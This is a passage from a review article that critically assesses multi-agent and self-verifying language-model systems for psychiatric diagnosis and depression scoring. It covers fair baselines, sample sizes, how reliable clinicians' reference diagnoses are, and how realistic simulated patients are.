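This habit has a large effect. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method on the DAIC-WOZ interviews and found that how much a combination overrated people on average largely determined how many it flagged as depressed. Telling the models to count only symptoms that the participant explicitly reported lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points. Resetting the cutoffs with the known scores of 40 people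 raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%.

Most of the audit agent's corrections probably lowered scores, since 41 of about 109 concerned overestimated severity and 27 concerned unsupported symptoms. An agent that took a point off nearly every score might achieve some of the same gain without understanding the interviews. Ye and colleagues could have used their 128 development interviews with known scores to test whether subtracting the average overestimate worked as well as adding the audit agent.

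### Who decides what counts as a hallucination?

Ye and colleagues count a case as containing a hallucination if the model inferred an unsupported symptom, invented behavior or raised the severity without justification. They report hallucinations in 29.7% of cases with a direct request, 21.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 7.6% with four agents.

That is a reasonable definition, but applying it takes judgment. The paper does not report who judged the cases, whether they knew which system produced each answer, or how often two judges agreed. It mentions a manual review of some cases, but only when discussing how easy the reasoning was to follow.

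The figures of 21.4% and 7.6% are also doubtful, because neither corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 37, or out of 111 if the researchers combined three runs. The direct-request row lists LLaMA-3.1's average error of 5.42, while the other two rows list Qwen2.5's, so part of the fall from 29.7% to 7.6% may come from changing the model.

The paper's own examples show how hard it is to tell whether the auditor is right. In one, the perception agent gives the maximum score for slowed movement, although the quoted speech mentions only tiredness, poor sleep, lost appetite, feeling useless and poor concentration. The auditor rates this symptom as partly supported. It also marks the reasoning agent's severity estimate as too high but leaves the total at 18, while the participant's own score was 20.

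In another example, the perception agent finds two mild signs worth one point each. These add up to 2, but the reasoning agent predicts 6, and the auditor lowers this to 4. The participant's questionnaire score was 5, so the answer best supported by the quoted speech, 2, would have had the largest error.

This shows that the paper's two aims conflict. A strict auditor removes every symptom the participant did not mention, but people also report symptoms on the questionnaire that never come up in the interview. Guessing at those symptoms can lower the average error but also add hallucinations.

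The auditor also saw only the participant's side of each conversation. The researchers had removed the interviewer's words because models can use them as a shortcut to the answer. If a participant replied "not really", the auditor could not tell what the person was denying.

### A second audit and a simpler correction

Chen and Peng tested their checker on an extended version of the same collection, using Qwen2.5-72B. Four specialist agents score different groups of PHQ-8 symptoms, then the checker reviews the whole profile. The full system screened 80.4% of people correctly, compared with 76.8% without the audit and revision. These percentages are consistent with 45 and 43 correct results in a test set of 56 people. A single model that reasoned step by step was right for about 42.

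The researchers then applied a statistical formula, fitted to labeled interviews, to the agents' finished scores. This raised accuracy to 84%, with two more people classified correctly. It also reduced the average error in the total score from 3.96 to 3.41 points, about five times the reduction from the whole verification stage (4.07 to 3.96).

Unlike the formula, the agents can provide a record of which remarks support each score, what the checker questioned and what changed. A clinician could use that record to find mistakes, even ones the checker missed.

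### One model checking its own diagnoses

Depression scores cover only part of diagnosis. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues at UCSF, 2026) tested self-checking across a wide range of disorders. It used 106 teaching cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook, whose authors had assigned them 163 diagnoses in total.

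The researchers compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3-pro, with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated intermediate steps before answering, which the paper calls simulated reasoning.

Each model first listed every diagnosis it judged applicable. In the self-verification step, the same model compared these diagnoses two at a time to determine whether both were necessary or one explained the other better. This step removed rejected diagnoses from the list but could not add new ones.

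| Model | Correct diagnoses before | Correct after | False diagnoses before | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 | 121 | 133 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 | 120 | 108 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 127 | 121 | 86 | 67 |
| o3-pro, with reasoning | 135 | 126 | 48 | 40 |

Averaged over the cases, the check raised precision for all four models, from 0.53 to 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.76 to 0.78 for o3-pro. Every model also lost some correct diagnoses when it checked its list, and sensitivity fell by two to four percentage points. Across the models, self-verification and reasoning each significantly improved precision, but neither had a statistically significant effect on sensitivity.

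The check removed 54 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's false diagnoses and lost three correct ones, which is an excellent trade. The trade was poor for o3-pro, whose combined total of false and missed diagnoses rose from 76 to 77. Sarma and colleagues describe o3-pro with self-verification as the best performer overall, but a clinic more worried about missed diagnoses than false ones would do better to skip the check.

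Switching to a reasoning model helped more than checking did, at least for OpenAI's models. Without the check, o3-pro gave 60 fewer false diagnoses than GPT-4.1 and 10 more correct ones. Reasoning may not explain the whole improvement, since the two models probably differ in other ways too.

The study obtained all these benefits with one model. The second prompt could be called a checking agent, but it ran on the same model as the first. The study did not test whether a different model would have been a better checker.

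The self-verification prompt may not have included the case. The published version names the two diagnoses but has no space for a case description, and the researchers ran each prompt without any earlier input. If the published prompt is complete, the model was judging whether the two disorders usually need separate diagnoses, not whether this patient had them. This check could remove redundant diagnoses but could not catch an invented symptom.

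The procedure also needs at least two diagnoses to compare. If a model's only diagnosis for Mara were major depressive disorder, the check would not run. It also cannot return a result of "no disorder". One of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, and every model gave that person at least one disorder.

### Which agent earned the improvement?

*AI Psychiatrist Assistant* (Greene, Blair and colleagues, 2026) also divides depression assessment among four agents. One describes the person's symptoms and risk factors, and a judge agent reviews that description and sends it back for improvement. A third agent predicts a score from 0 to 3 for each PHQ-8 symptom, and a meta-review agent combines the results.

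The average error per symptom was 0.619 when the scoring agent received worked examples and 0.796 when it did not. The improvement came from the examples, since the same agent made both sets of predictions. A single model could use them too.

The judge's contribution is harder to measure. In AI Psychiatrist, an unofficial re-implementation of the system, the judge rates each description from 1 to 5 and sends it back for revision if the rating is below 4. Greene and colleagues report that both the judge and a human expert rated the descriptions as coherent, specific and reasonably accurate. The expert's assessment is better evidence, because the system revises the descriptions until the judge accepts them.

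The meta-review agent correctly classified 78% of people as depressed or not, which Greene and colleagues consider comparable to a human expert. The re-implementation uses the DAIC-WOZ interviews, where 57 of the 189 participants screened positive by Lin's count. A program that always answered "not depressed" would be right for about 70% of those participants. The proportion may differ in the group that Greene and colleagues tested, but 78% is less impressive than it appears. Showing what the meta-review agent adds would require comparing its answers with a simple sum of the eight symptom scores.

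According to the re-implementation's documentation, these transcripts also often lack the information needed to determine a PHQ-8 score, because the interviewer did not ask how often each symptom had occurred over two weeks. The software can leave a symptom unscored when the evidence is missing. This is sensible, but it makes average errors harder to compare between systems, since a system that skips the difficult symptoms will look more accurate.

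### A checker that follows the majority

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* uses a reasoning agent to reconcile several models' diagnoses. Its instructions tell it to keep to what the patient said, prefer diagnoses that several models support, and give less weight to "Unknown" or an answer that only one model gives. If only one model noticed Mara's ten days of mania, this preference for agreement would count against that model's diagnosis, as a majority vote would.

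For psychiatry, the paper gives one worked example and no accuracy figures. It claims that its system is more consistent than a single model but reports no comparison that could establish this.

In the example, a patient has flashbacks after an accident and avoids driving and loud noises. Two models diagnose PTSD and the third answers "Unknown". The reasoning agent lists the symptom groups that PTSD requires, including changes in mood or thinking and heightened arousal, neither of which comes up in the short conversation. The agent also notes that the patient hasn't said when the accident happened, which matters because acute stress disorder can cause similar symptoms in the first month.

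The checking agent then chooses PTSD, partly because two of the three models agree. This matches the reference diagnosis, but the conversation doesn't establish that the patient has PTSD. The agent had found the gaps that a checker should find, and one model's answer of "Unknown" was a good reason to ask for more information.

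## What is a fair comparison between several agents and one model?

A fair comparison gives the single model every advantage the multi-agent system has, apart from the extra agents. Otherwise, the system may do better because it runs on a better model, has more of the patient's record, can look up the diagnostic criteria or makes ten attempts instead of one.

None of the psychiatric studies covered here does all of this. In one test on general reasoning questions, several agents scored one to three percentage points higher than repeated runs of one model using the same amount of computation. Results in medicine range from large gains to small losses, and most of the largest gains come from poorly controlled comparisons.

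### A specialized pipeline that lost to a chatbot

A poorly controlled comparison can also make a complex system look worse than it is. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-3.5 first extracts the symptoms from a clinician's description. A search program then finds the 10 to 30 most similar entries for each symptom in a database copied from the DSM-5-TR. GPT-3.5 discards false matches, such as a symptom the patient denies, and the system ranks the disorders linked to the remaining entries.

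The researchers tested CapyEngine on 35 case questions from medical and psychology licensing exams. ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians (two psychologists and a trainee) also listed about ten possible diagnoses for each case.

| Correct diagnosis | CapyEngine | ChatGPT-4o | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the first ten | 22 (63%) | 35 (100%) | 29 (83%) |
| Among the first five | 20 (57%) | 35 (100%) | 29 (83%) |
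| Ranked first | 17 (49%) | 11 (31%) | 20 (57%) |

ChatGPT-4o clearly outperformed CapyEngine on the first two measures. But it is newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, which CapyEngine runs on, so the result can't show whether the pipeline helped or hurt. Wang and Jiang acknowledge this and suggest testing GPT-3.5 without the pipeline or rebuilding CapyEngine on GPT-4o. ChatGPT-4o may also have seen the exam questions during training.

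CapyEngine ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than ChatGPT-4o, but the difference of six cases was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4o was also asked for the "top ten potential diagnoses" without being explicitly told to put the likeliest first, whereas CapyEngine sorts its list by likelihood.

The paper presents CapyEngine's consistency as an advantage, because its accuracy fell least when scoring counted only the first diagnosis instead of the first ten. This is weak evidence of reliability, since a program that offered only one diagnosis per patient would show no fall at all, however often it was wrong.

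### What each control rules out

The multi-agent system and the single agent should use the same backbone model, so that a difference in results can't be due to one having a better model. The settings should match too, including how long the model may reason before it answers.

Both sides also need the same information about the patient. *An LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Debate System for Mendelian Diseases* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong result for debate in diagnosing single-gene disorders. One agent ranks suspect genes by running an algorithm on the patient's genetic data. Another, based on GPT-4, ranks them using its knowledge of what the genes do. A third, also based on GPT-4, weighs the two rankings and gives the final answer. This third agent put the correct gene first 10 to 16.6 percentage points more often than the GPT-4 agent that worked alone.

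However, the final agent had the algorithm's ranking and the lone agent did not, so much of the gain may come from better information. Similarly, if one agent in a psychiatric system had access to Mara's pharmacy record, the system would be more likely to identify her steroid use, but so would a single model with the same record.

The single model and the agents should also have the same diagnostic criteria, retrieval and worked examples, for the same reason. *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found that every agent system was more accurate than its baseline model. In studies of a single agent that could use tools, the median gain was 53 percentage points, so a model can evidently improve a great deal without other agents.

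Computation is harder to match. A majority vote over several runs of one model can beat a single run, so a multi-agent system that calls its model nine times should be compared with a single model given about nine attempts. Matching the total amount of text processed is better still, because agents in a debate reread a growing transcript, which makes later calls longer.

This control works for finished transcripts but not for live interviews, because nobody can interview Mara nine times from scratch. In a live interview, the single model could instead have more time to plan each question.

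Even with these controls, a multi-agent system usually changes several things at once. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, argue that a rigorous test should separate the effects of extra attempts, different roles, combining answers and discussion. Researchers could do this by adding one feature at a time:

- One run of one model
- A vote among several runs of the same model
- A vote among agents with different roles
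- The same agents after they have read one another's answers

If accuracy rises when one model gets several votes and then stays flat, the roles and the discussion add nothing.

A team that spends weeks refining its multi-agent system's instructions should put equal effort into the single model's instructions, and it should not use the test cases to refine either set.

### Which controls the psychiatric studies used

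This table covers the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of an extra agent or a discussion, along with CapyEngine.

| Comparison | Same backbone | Same information and criteria | Repeated runs or equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiseMind, two agents or one | Yes | Mostly, but the single agent may have lacked the four explicit actions | None reported |
| PsyCIDRA, full or plain system (both have two agents) | Yes | No, the test measured added tools and guidance | No |
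| MoodAngels, debate or one agent | Yes | Mostly, but agents saw past cases in different forms | None reported |
| Audio diaries, debate or vote | Yes, the same three models | Yes | A vote, but among different models |
| Ye and colleagues, with or without the auditor | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Chen and Peng, with or without the audit | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| CapyEngine or ChatGPT-4o | No | No | None reported |

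MAGI's diagnosis test compared instructions given to one model, and DSM5AgentFlow had no single-model baseline, so neither appears here.

Most of these studies kept the underlying model the same, but none compared its system with a vote among repeated runs of one model. WiseMind's second agent may have helped because it specialized in conversation, or because the system used more computation on each answer. Testing a single agent with the same graph, the same four actions and a second attempt at each decision would help distinguish these explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues' design, which tests every pairing of two interviewers and two diagnosers, could also help if it included a single agent that does both jobs.

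### The evidence from other areas of medicine

A 2026 meta-analysis by Zhu, Li and colleagues, *The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*, combines eight comparisons of multi-agent systems with single models. Its supplement classifies all eight as tests of medical question answering, which is easier to score than the diagnosis of real patients.

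The supplement also rates how fair the comparisons were in the eight studies. Five studies used the same model and settings on both sides, and five gave both sides the same tools. Four allowed both sides the same amount of text, and the other four did not report this. Two studies met all three conditions. No study reported whether its authors had tuned their prompts on the test questions. A pooled average of these results would therefore measure the combined benefit of extra agents and any other differences between the two sides.

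The supplement separately lists five studies of disease diagnosis, and their gains look impressive.

| System and task | Single model | Several agents | What else may explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGut, digestive diseases | 52.9% | 97.8% | The baseline used only one type of data |
| Four specialist agents, bowel obstruction | 87.2% | 94.4% | The agents ran on different models from the baseline |
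| MAC, rare diseases | 19.7% | 34.1% | Four agents in repeated discussion used more computation |
| MAGIC, liver diseases | F1 68.6% | F1 81.4% | The agents had a knowledge graph and guideline checks |
| AD-MultiAgent, Alzheimer's disease | F1 78% | F1 88% | The baseline agent saw only one type of data |

The supplement labels the multi-agent column "same base model", but its list of models shows that the bowel study, DeepGut, used different ones. The single model was ChatGPT-5.0, while the agents used GPT-4V, Med-PaLM 2, BioGPT and LLaMA 4. DeepGut's test also had only 20 cases.

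MAC provides the best evidence of the five. It used GPT-4 for both the multi-agent system and the single model, tested them on 302 rare diseases, and found a gain of 14 points, which is too large to dismiss. But it did not include a vote among repeated GPT-4 runs, so it is unknown how much the discussion between agents contributed.

*Model confrontation and collaboration*, by Sun, Hong and colleagues, also reports strong results for debate. In its system, MCC, different models criticize one another's reasoning over several rounds. MCC scored 92.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 80% of simulated consultations. Physicians and laypeople both rated its written answers to medical questions above those of every individual model. But because MCC mixes models, there is no single underlying model to compare it with cleanly.

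Some newer studies use stronger baselines. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares its agents with a single model given five worked examples and with a single model given three attempts. It reports consistent gains, though three attempts may still use less computation than the agents. *STAGE-Med* (2026) restricts most of its agents to different parts of a guideline-based list of diagnostic steps. This system outperformed a multi-agent version without those restrictions, which suggests that the division of work matters as well as the number of agents.

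In Bokov and colleagues' own test on 190 published hospital cases, the agent group's final report scored higher than the main specialist agent's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The same model played every specialist, but the final report also drew on the other specialists' opinions and on rounds of revision, so the group again did more work than the single agent.

### What happens with equal computation

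*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tests the computation problem most directly. It used Llama 3.1 70B for every agent and asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Each method could use up to about 20 times the computation of a single step-by-step answer.

A single answer from the model was correct 64.3% of the time. A vote among ten runs raised this to 68.7%, and debate among four agents raised it to 70.0%. A mixture of agents did best, at 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model draft answers, further copies read and improve the drafts, and a final copy combines them. Voting among ten runs therefore achieved more than three-quarters of debate's gain and about 60% of the best method's gain.

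Debate still led the vote by 1.3 points, and the mixture led it by 2.7. These leads may be slightly too high, because they compare each method's best-scoring version on the questions used to choose it. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, but the differences between methods are more certain because every method answered the same questions.

This is still the best evidence that interaction between agents can improve results beyond what extra attempts achieve. The result differs from Choi and colleagues' finding that votes usually beat debate, perhaps because Wunderlich and colleagues tried many combinations of agents and rounds. Adding agents helped up to a total of four, while adding rounds of debate did little. Having one model repeatedly criticize and revise its own answer produced worse results than using a single answer, which is a reason for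 caution about systems that rely on a model to check itself.

Multiple-choice questions supply all the evidence and list the possible answers. A psychiatric interview does neither, so the results may not carry over.

### Does the advantage shrink as single models improve?

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so other agents have less to correct. Similarly, Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation raised accuracy by only 2.2 points on questions the model usually answered correctly, but by 9.0 points on those it usually got wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues summarize an experiment in which models screened research abstracts and debate helped the weakest model most.

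The trend is less clear in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested six multi-agent systems on several backbone models and compared each system with the same model alone. The table totals the results from three sets of 100 text questions.

| Backbone | Correct alone, of 300 | Range for the six systems | Systems better than the model alone |
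|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 174 | 149–184 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 197 | 185–207 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 217 | 206–214 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 238 | 239–245 | 6 |

When built on GPT-5.2, all six systems did worse than GPT-5.2 alone, even though they could use more computation. But when built on Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest single model, all six did slightly better than it did alone. Most of the shortfall against GPT-5.2 was on PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts. On the other two sets combined, three of the six systems beat GPT-5.2 and three fell one or two answers short. Differences of a few answers in 300 could be due to chance.

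The gains may have been so small because agents usually repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. An automated auditor found this problem in 98% of cases when it reviewed the transcripts. It also found that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5%. The auditor flagged more problems than human experts did, so these rates may be somewhat high.

Newer single models can also match older groups of models. On MedQA, MCC's debating models scored 92.6%, while GPT-5.2 alone answered 94 of 100 questions correctly and Gemini-3-Flash answered 93. On PubMedQA, however, MCC scored 84.8%, while GPT-5.2 answered 77 of 100 questions correctly and Gemini-3-Flash answered 79.

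Several agents therefore probably help less on tasks that a single model already does well. Single models do not yet interview patients well, so other agents have more to correct there. Developers should repeat the single-model comparison whenever they change the underlying model, because an agent that helped an older model may only add cost to a newer one.

### Cost and delay

Several agents usually cost more to run than one model. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) tested two systems that plan their work and use tools. They were modestly more accurate than a plain model but used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. In the abstract-screening experiment, by contrast, a simple majority vote performed best and cost less than a fourteenth as much as having a stronger model judge the answers.

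Delay matters most in a live interview. A clinic could run several agents on a finished transcript overnight, but Mara might give up if she had to wait a minute for each question.

Dividing work among agents can also save money. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) gave models batches of 5 to 80 tasks, such as finding information in records and calculating doses. Either a single agent handled the whole batch or each task went to its own agent. As the batches grew, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%, while the separate agents' accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The separate agents also used up to 65 times less text.

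This is a good reason not to give one model 80 unrelated tasks at once. It doesn't show that agents need to collaborate, because a simple program could send the same model one task at a time.

### How many cases would settle it?

Suppose a multi-agent system is right for 85% of patients and a single model for 80%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each system sees different patients, the number needed in each group is

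n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The study needs about 1,800 patients in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many.

Testing both systems on the same cases is more efficient, because only the cases in which exactly one system is right reveal a difference. If D is the share of such cases, the total needed is approximately

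n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.05²) / 0.05²

Suppose only the multi-agent system is right in 10% of cases and only the single model is right in 5%. Then D, the share of cases in which exactly one system is right, is 0.15, and the study needs about 460 cases. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, D would be 0.29 and the study would need about 900 cases, still half the total needed to test each system on a separate group of cases. Systems that share a backbone tend to make the same mistakes, so D will often be below 0.29.

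MoodAngels' 561 test cases could be enough to detect a five-point difference, but WiseMind's 64 diagnoses, PsyCIDRA's 81 new patients and CapyEngine's 35 questions are far too few. Wang and Jiang also compared answers to the same questions using a statistical test designed for separate groups, so they lost the benefit of matched cases.

Researchers can easily reuse transcripts and simulated patients, but a real person's first interview can affect their answers in the second. The first might remind Mara of the ten days and the boat, and the second system would then get credit for finding them. A study of live interviews would have to randomize which system goes first or give each system its own patients, and using separate patients brings the required sample size back to about 900 per group.

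## How trustworthy are the diagnoses and patients used in testing?

A study can mislead if the diagnoses it counts as correct are wrong or its patients are unlike real ones, even if it recruits enough patients and gives the systems it compares the same model, evidence and computation. Clinicians who interview the same person separately often disagree, especially about depression and generalized anxiety, which many of these systems try to detect. Simulated patients tend to explain themselves more clearly than real patients do. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, a program can often identify the depressed participants without reading anything they said.

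### How often clinicians agree

Before DSM-5 came out in 2013, researchers tested its criteria on patients at eleven academic centers. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and then each completed a computerized checklist of symptoms. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), patients with several disorders or an unclear presentation could take part, so conditions were close to ordinary practice.

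The table gives the agreement between clinicians as kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column comes from *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025), a meta-analysis of 93 studies.

| Disorder | DSM-5 field trials | Lowest and highest clinic | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.60 |
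| Bipolar I | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 | – |
| Borderline personality | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.65 (personality disorders) |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 | 0.70 (psychotic disorders) |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 | – |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.20 | one clinic only | 0.65 (anxiety disorders) |

Of these six disorders, PTSD has the highest kappa in the field trials and the lowest in the meta-analysis, so kappa evidently depends on the patients and the method as well as the disorder. At one clinic, agreement on major depression was so low that it could have been due to chance.

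Measured agreement is higher when both clinicians attend the same interview. Reed, Sharan and colleagues used that design in 13 countries for *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (2018). Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. In *The Italian ICD-11 field trial*, Luciano, Sampogna and colleagues (2020) report a kappa of 0.85 for schizophrenia. The shared interview removes a major source of disagreement because both clinicians hear the same answers to the same questions, though ICD-11's guidelines may also be clearer than the DSM's.

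Standardized questions also help. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues, covers studies that repeated such interviews with the same people. Agreement between interviews, measured by kappa, was 0.55 for psychoses outside the mood disorders and 0.74 for bipolar disorders. Overall kappa was 0.69 across 46 studies of 8,146 people, according to HealthDay's *diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026).

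For major depression, *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 in 60 people who took the same interview twice, far above the 0.28 from the DSM-5 trials. But the DIA-X-5 kappa for social anxiety disorder was only 0.29, compared with 0.88 in the ICD-11 study.

Structured interviews and ordinary clinical diagnosis also disagree. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia*, pooled 15 comparisons for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and found an average kappa of 0.41. A system that follows the MINI's questions could therefore score well against a structured interview but poorly against a psychiatrist's notes on the same patients.

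Doctors often disagree on a diagnosis even when they read the same text. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose two of nine written cases each, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and years of experience made no significant difference.

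### What an unreliable reference does to a score

Suppose half of a group of patients has depression, and two clinicians each judge a patient correctly with probability r. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability r² + (1 − r)². Chance agreement is 0.5, so

kappa = (r² + (1 − r)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2r − 1)²

A kappa of 0.28 then corresponds to an r of about 0.76. Patients in real clinics don't divide so evenly, and they may tell two interviewers different things, but the figure gives a rough idea of how often one clinician's label might be wrong. A label is right here if it matches the diagnosis that complete information would support.

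If one such clinician's diagnoses are the reference for 1,000 patients, a system matches the reference when it and the clinician are both right or both wrong.

| System | Actually right | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 1,000 | 765 |
| Right 90% of the time | 900 | 712 |
| Right 80% of the time | 800 | 659 |
| Makes exactly the clinician's mistakes | 765 | 1,000 |

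The perfect system appears to be wrong for almost a quarter of patients. The ten-point difference between the next two systems shrinks to about five, because every true difference is multiplied by 2r − 1, or 0.53. Studies need many more patients to detect these smaller differences. Detecting a difference between 85% and 80% accuracy takes about 900 patients per group with a perfect reference, but would take about 4,900 with this one.

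The last row is more worrying because the least accurate system gets the highest score. This can happen to a milder degree whenever a system and the reference miss the same thing. If a clinician recorded Mara's diagnosis as depression, a system that never asked about mania would get credit for agreeing, and one that found out about the ten days would lose a point.

Errors in the reference diagnoses especially distort measured sensitivity when a disorder is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have bipolar disorder, and the clinician misses 10 of them and wrongly diagnoses 2% of the other 950, or 19 people. The clinician has then diagnosed 59 people with bipolar disorder, but only 40 of them have it. A system that diagnosed everyone correctly would identify only those 40 of the 59, so its measured sensitivity would be 68%.

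In Sun and colleagues' test on hospital notes, GPT-4.0 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly for 71.7% of patients. This figure is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the mismatches were due to a wrong discharge diagnosis.

### More raters, or more time

One remedy is to have several clinicians diagnose each patient independently and take the majority diagnosis. If each is right 76% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time. As with votes among agents, shared mistakes limit the benefit. In one of Boberg and colleagues' cases, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia, the reference diagnosis. In another, 45% diagnosed personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. If the reference diagnoses were right, the most common diagnosis was wrong in both cases. Boberg and colleagues set the reference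 diagnoses by expert consensus and describe them as informed points of comparison.

Taking a majority vote discards useful information about how much the raters disagreed. Researchers could report a system's accuracy separately for patients on whom the raters agreed and those on whom they didn't, because confidently misdiagnosing a clear case is a different problem from choosing the less popular diagnosis when psychiatrists are divided.

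New evidence can correct errors that all the raters share. In the LEAD approach (longitudinal, expert, all data), experts follow a patient over time and use every available source. For Mara, that could mean talking to her sister, checking when she took steroids, and seeing whether she has another period of little sleep and high spending while off them. One such episode would help settle her diagnosis more than many further opinions on her first interview. Rocha Neto and colleagues call LEAD the "missing gold standard" and wanted to include it in their review, but their searches found few results. LEAD takes time and money, and a patient's condition can change during follow-up.

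### Patients who explain themselves too well

Researchers can avoid an uncertain reference diagnosis by inventing the patient, because whoever writes the profile decides which disorder the patient has. But the invented patient may not behave like someone with that disorder.

Xu and colleagues compared simulated patients with real outpatients in Shanghai and noticed that the simulated patients gave longer answers, revealed their symptoms all at once, and spoke in polished sentences. These differences make an interviewer look better than it is. If a simulated Mara is asked how she has been sleeping, she may volunteer the ten days of high energy in the same answer.

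The researchers rewrote the patient's instructions and drew the length of each answer from the lengths in real conversations. A language model then rated the patients from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including brevity, honesty and restraint. With Qwen3-32B playing the patient, the average rose from 3.05 under an earlier method to 4.67, compared with 4.30 for transcripts of real patients. Real people ramble, and some hide things. The simulated patients scored higher than the real ones on all six qualities, so the rating can't measure realism alone.

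Some profiles also match the system under test too closely. Wu and colleagues generated most of WiseMind's patients from the same DSM decision paths that WiseMind follows, and every patient in DIPSY fully meets the criteria for one target disorder. Patients written from a list of criteria have those symptoms for the required time and little else, so the test mostly measures whether the system can recover the list. Many real patients have four symptoms instead of the required five, or can't remember when their symptoms began.

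To reduce these problems, Mohammadi and colleagues built PsyCPG, a program that turns clinical records into patient profiles. A language model expands each record into a life story with a personality and social background. A second model call checks the story against the record and lists every fact with a rule for when the patient may reveal it. The patient may volunteer some facts, mention others when the topic comes up, and give others only in answer to a direct question. The patient may also withhold sensitive facts at first.

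Two psychology experts then interviewed simulated patients based on 30 records. Each record was used to create two versions of the patient, one with a PsyCPG profile and one in which the model received only the record and an instruction to play the patient. Each expert interviewed one version for every record, without knowing which it was.

| Result, of 30 interviews | Record only | PsyCPG |
|---|---|---|
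| Expert's first diagnosis matched the intended one | 24 | 29 |
| At least one error flag | 16 | 4 |
| Revealed too much | 11 | 3 |
| Artificial expression | 12 | 2 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 | 1 |

Two experts rated the patients as clearly less talkative and more natural with PsyCPG, but they used an unvalidated rating form. The improvement in diagnosis is less certain. Five cases changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, but a result this one-sided would occur about one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good.

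PsyCPG's patients may also be clearer examples of their disorders than real people are. The diagnoses matched in 29 of 30 cases, while the doctors in Boberg and colleagues' survey matched the reference for 66% of written cases, even though they only had to choose from 30 disorders. The comparison is loose because the cases differed. The program has the diagnosis when it writes the profile, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce clues even though the patient never receives the diagnosis. Quality checks also removed 108 of the 320 selected cases, which may have left the clearer ones. In the main test of 81 new patients, GPT-5.6 Terra played the interviewer, the diagnoser and the patient, and a model may interpret its own descriptions of symptoms more accurately than someone else's.

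### What DAIC-WOZ measures

Researchers often use DAIC-WOZ partly because it has real participants, but the dataset is small. Its 189 interviews are officially split into 107 for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. Only 12 of the 35 people in the development group count as depressed, so each one a system misses lowers its measured sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

The systems try to predict each participant's self-reported PHQ-8 score. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) point out in *DAIC-WOZ* that a person's mood, other disorders and tendency to exaggerate can all affect their answers. Because the score measures only the severity of depressive symptoms, a system could predict it perfectly and still be unable to tell major depression from bipolar disorder.

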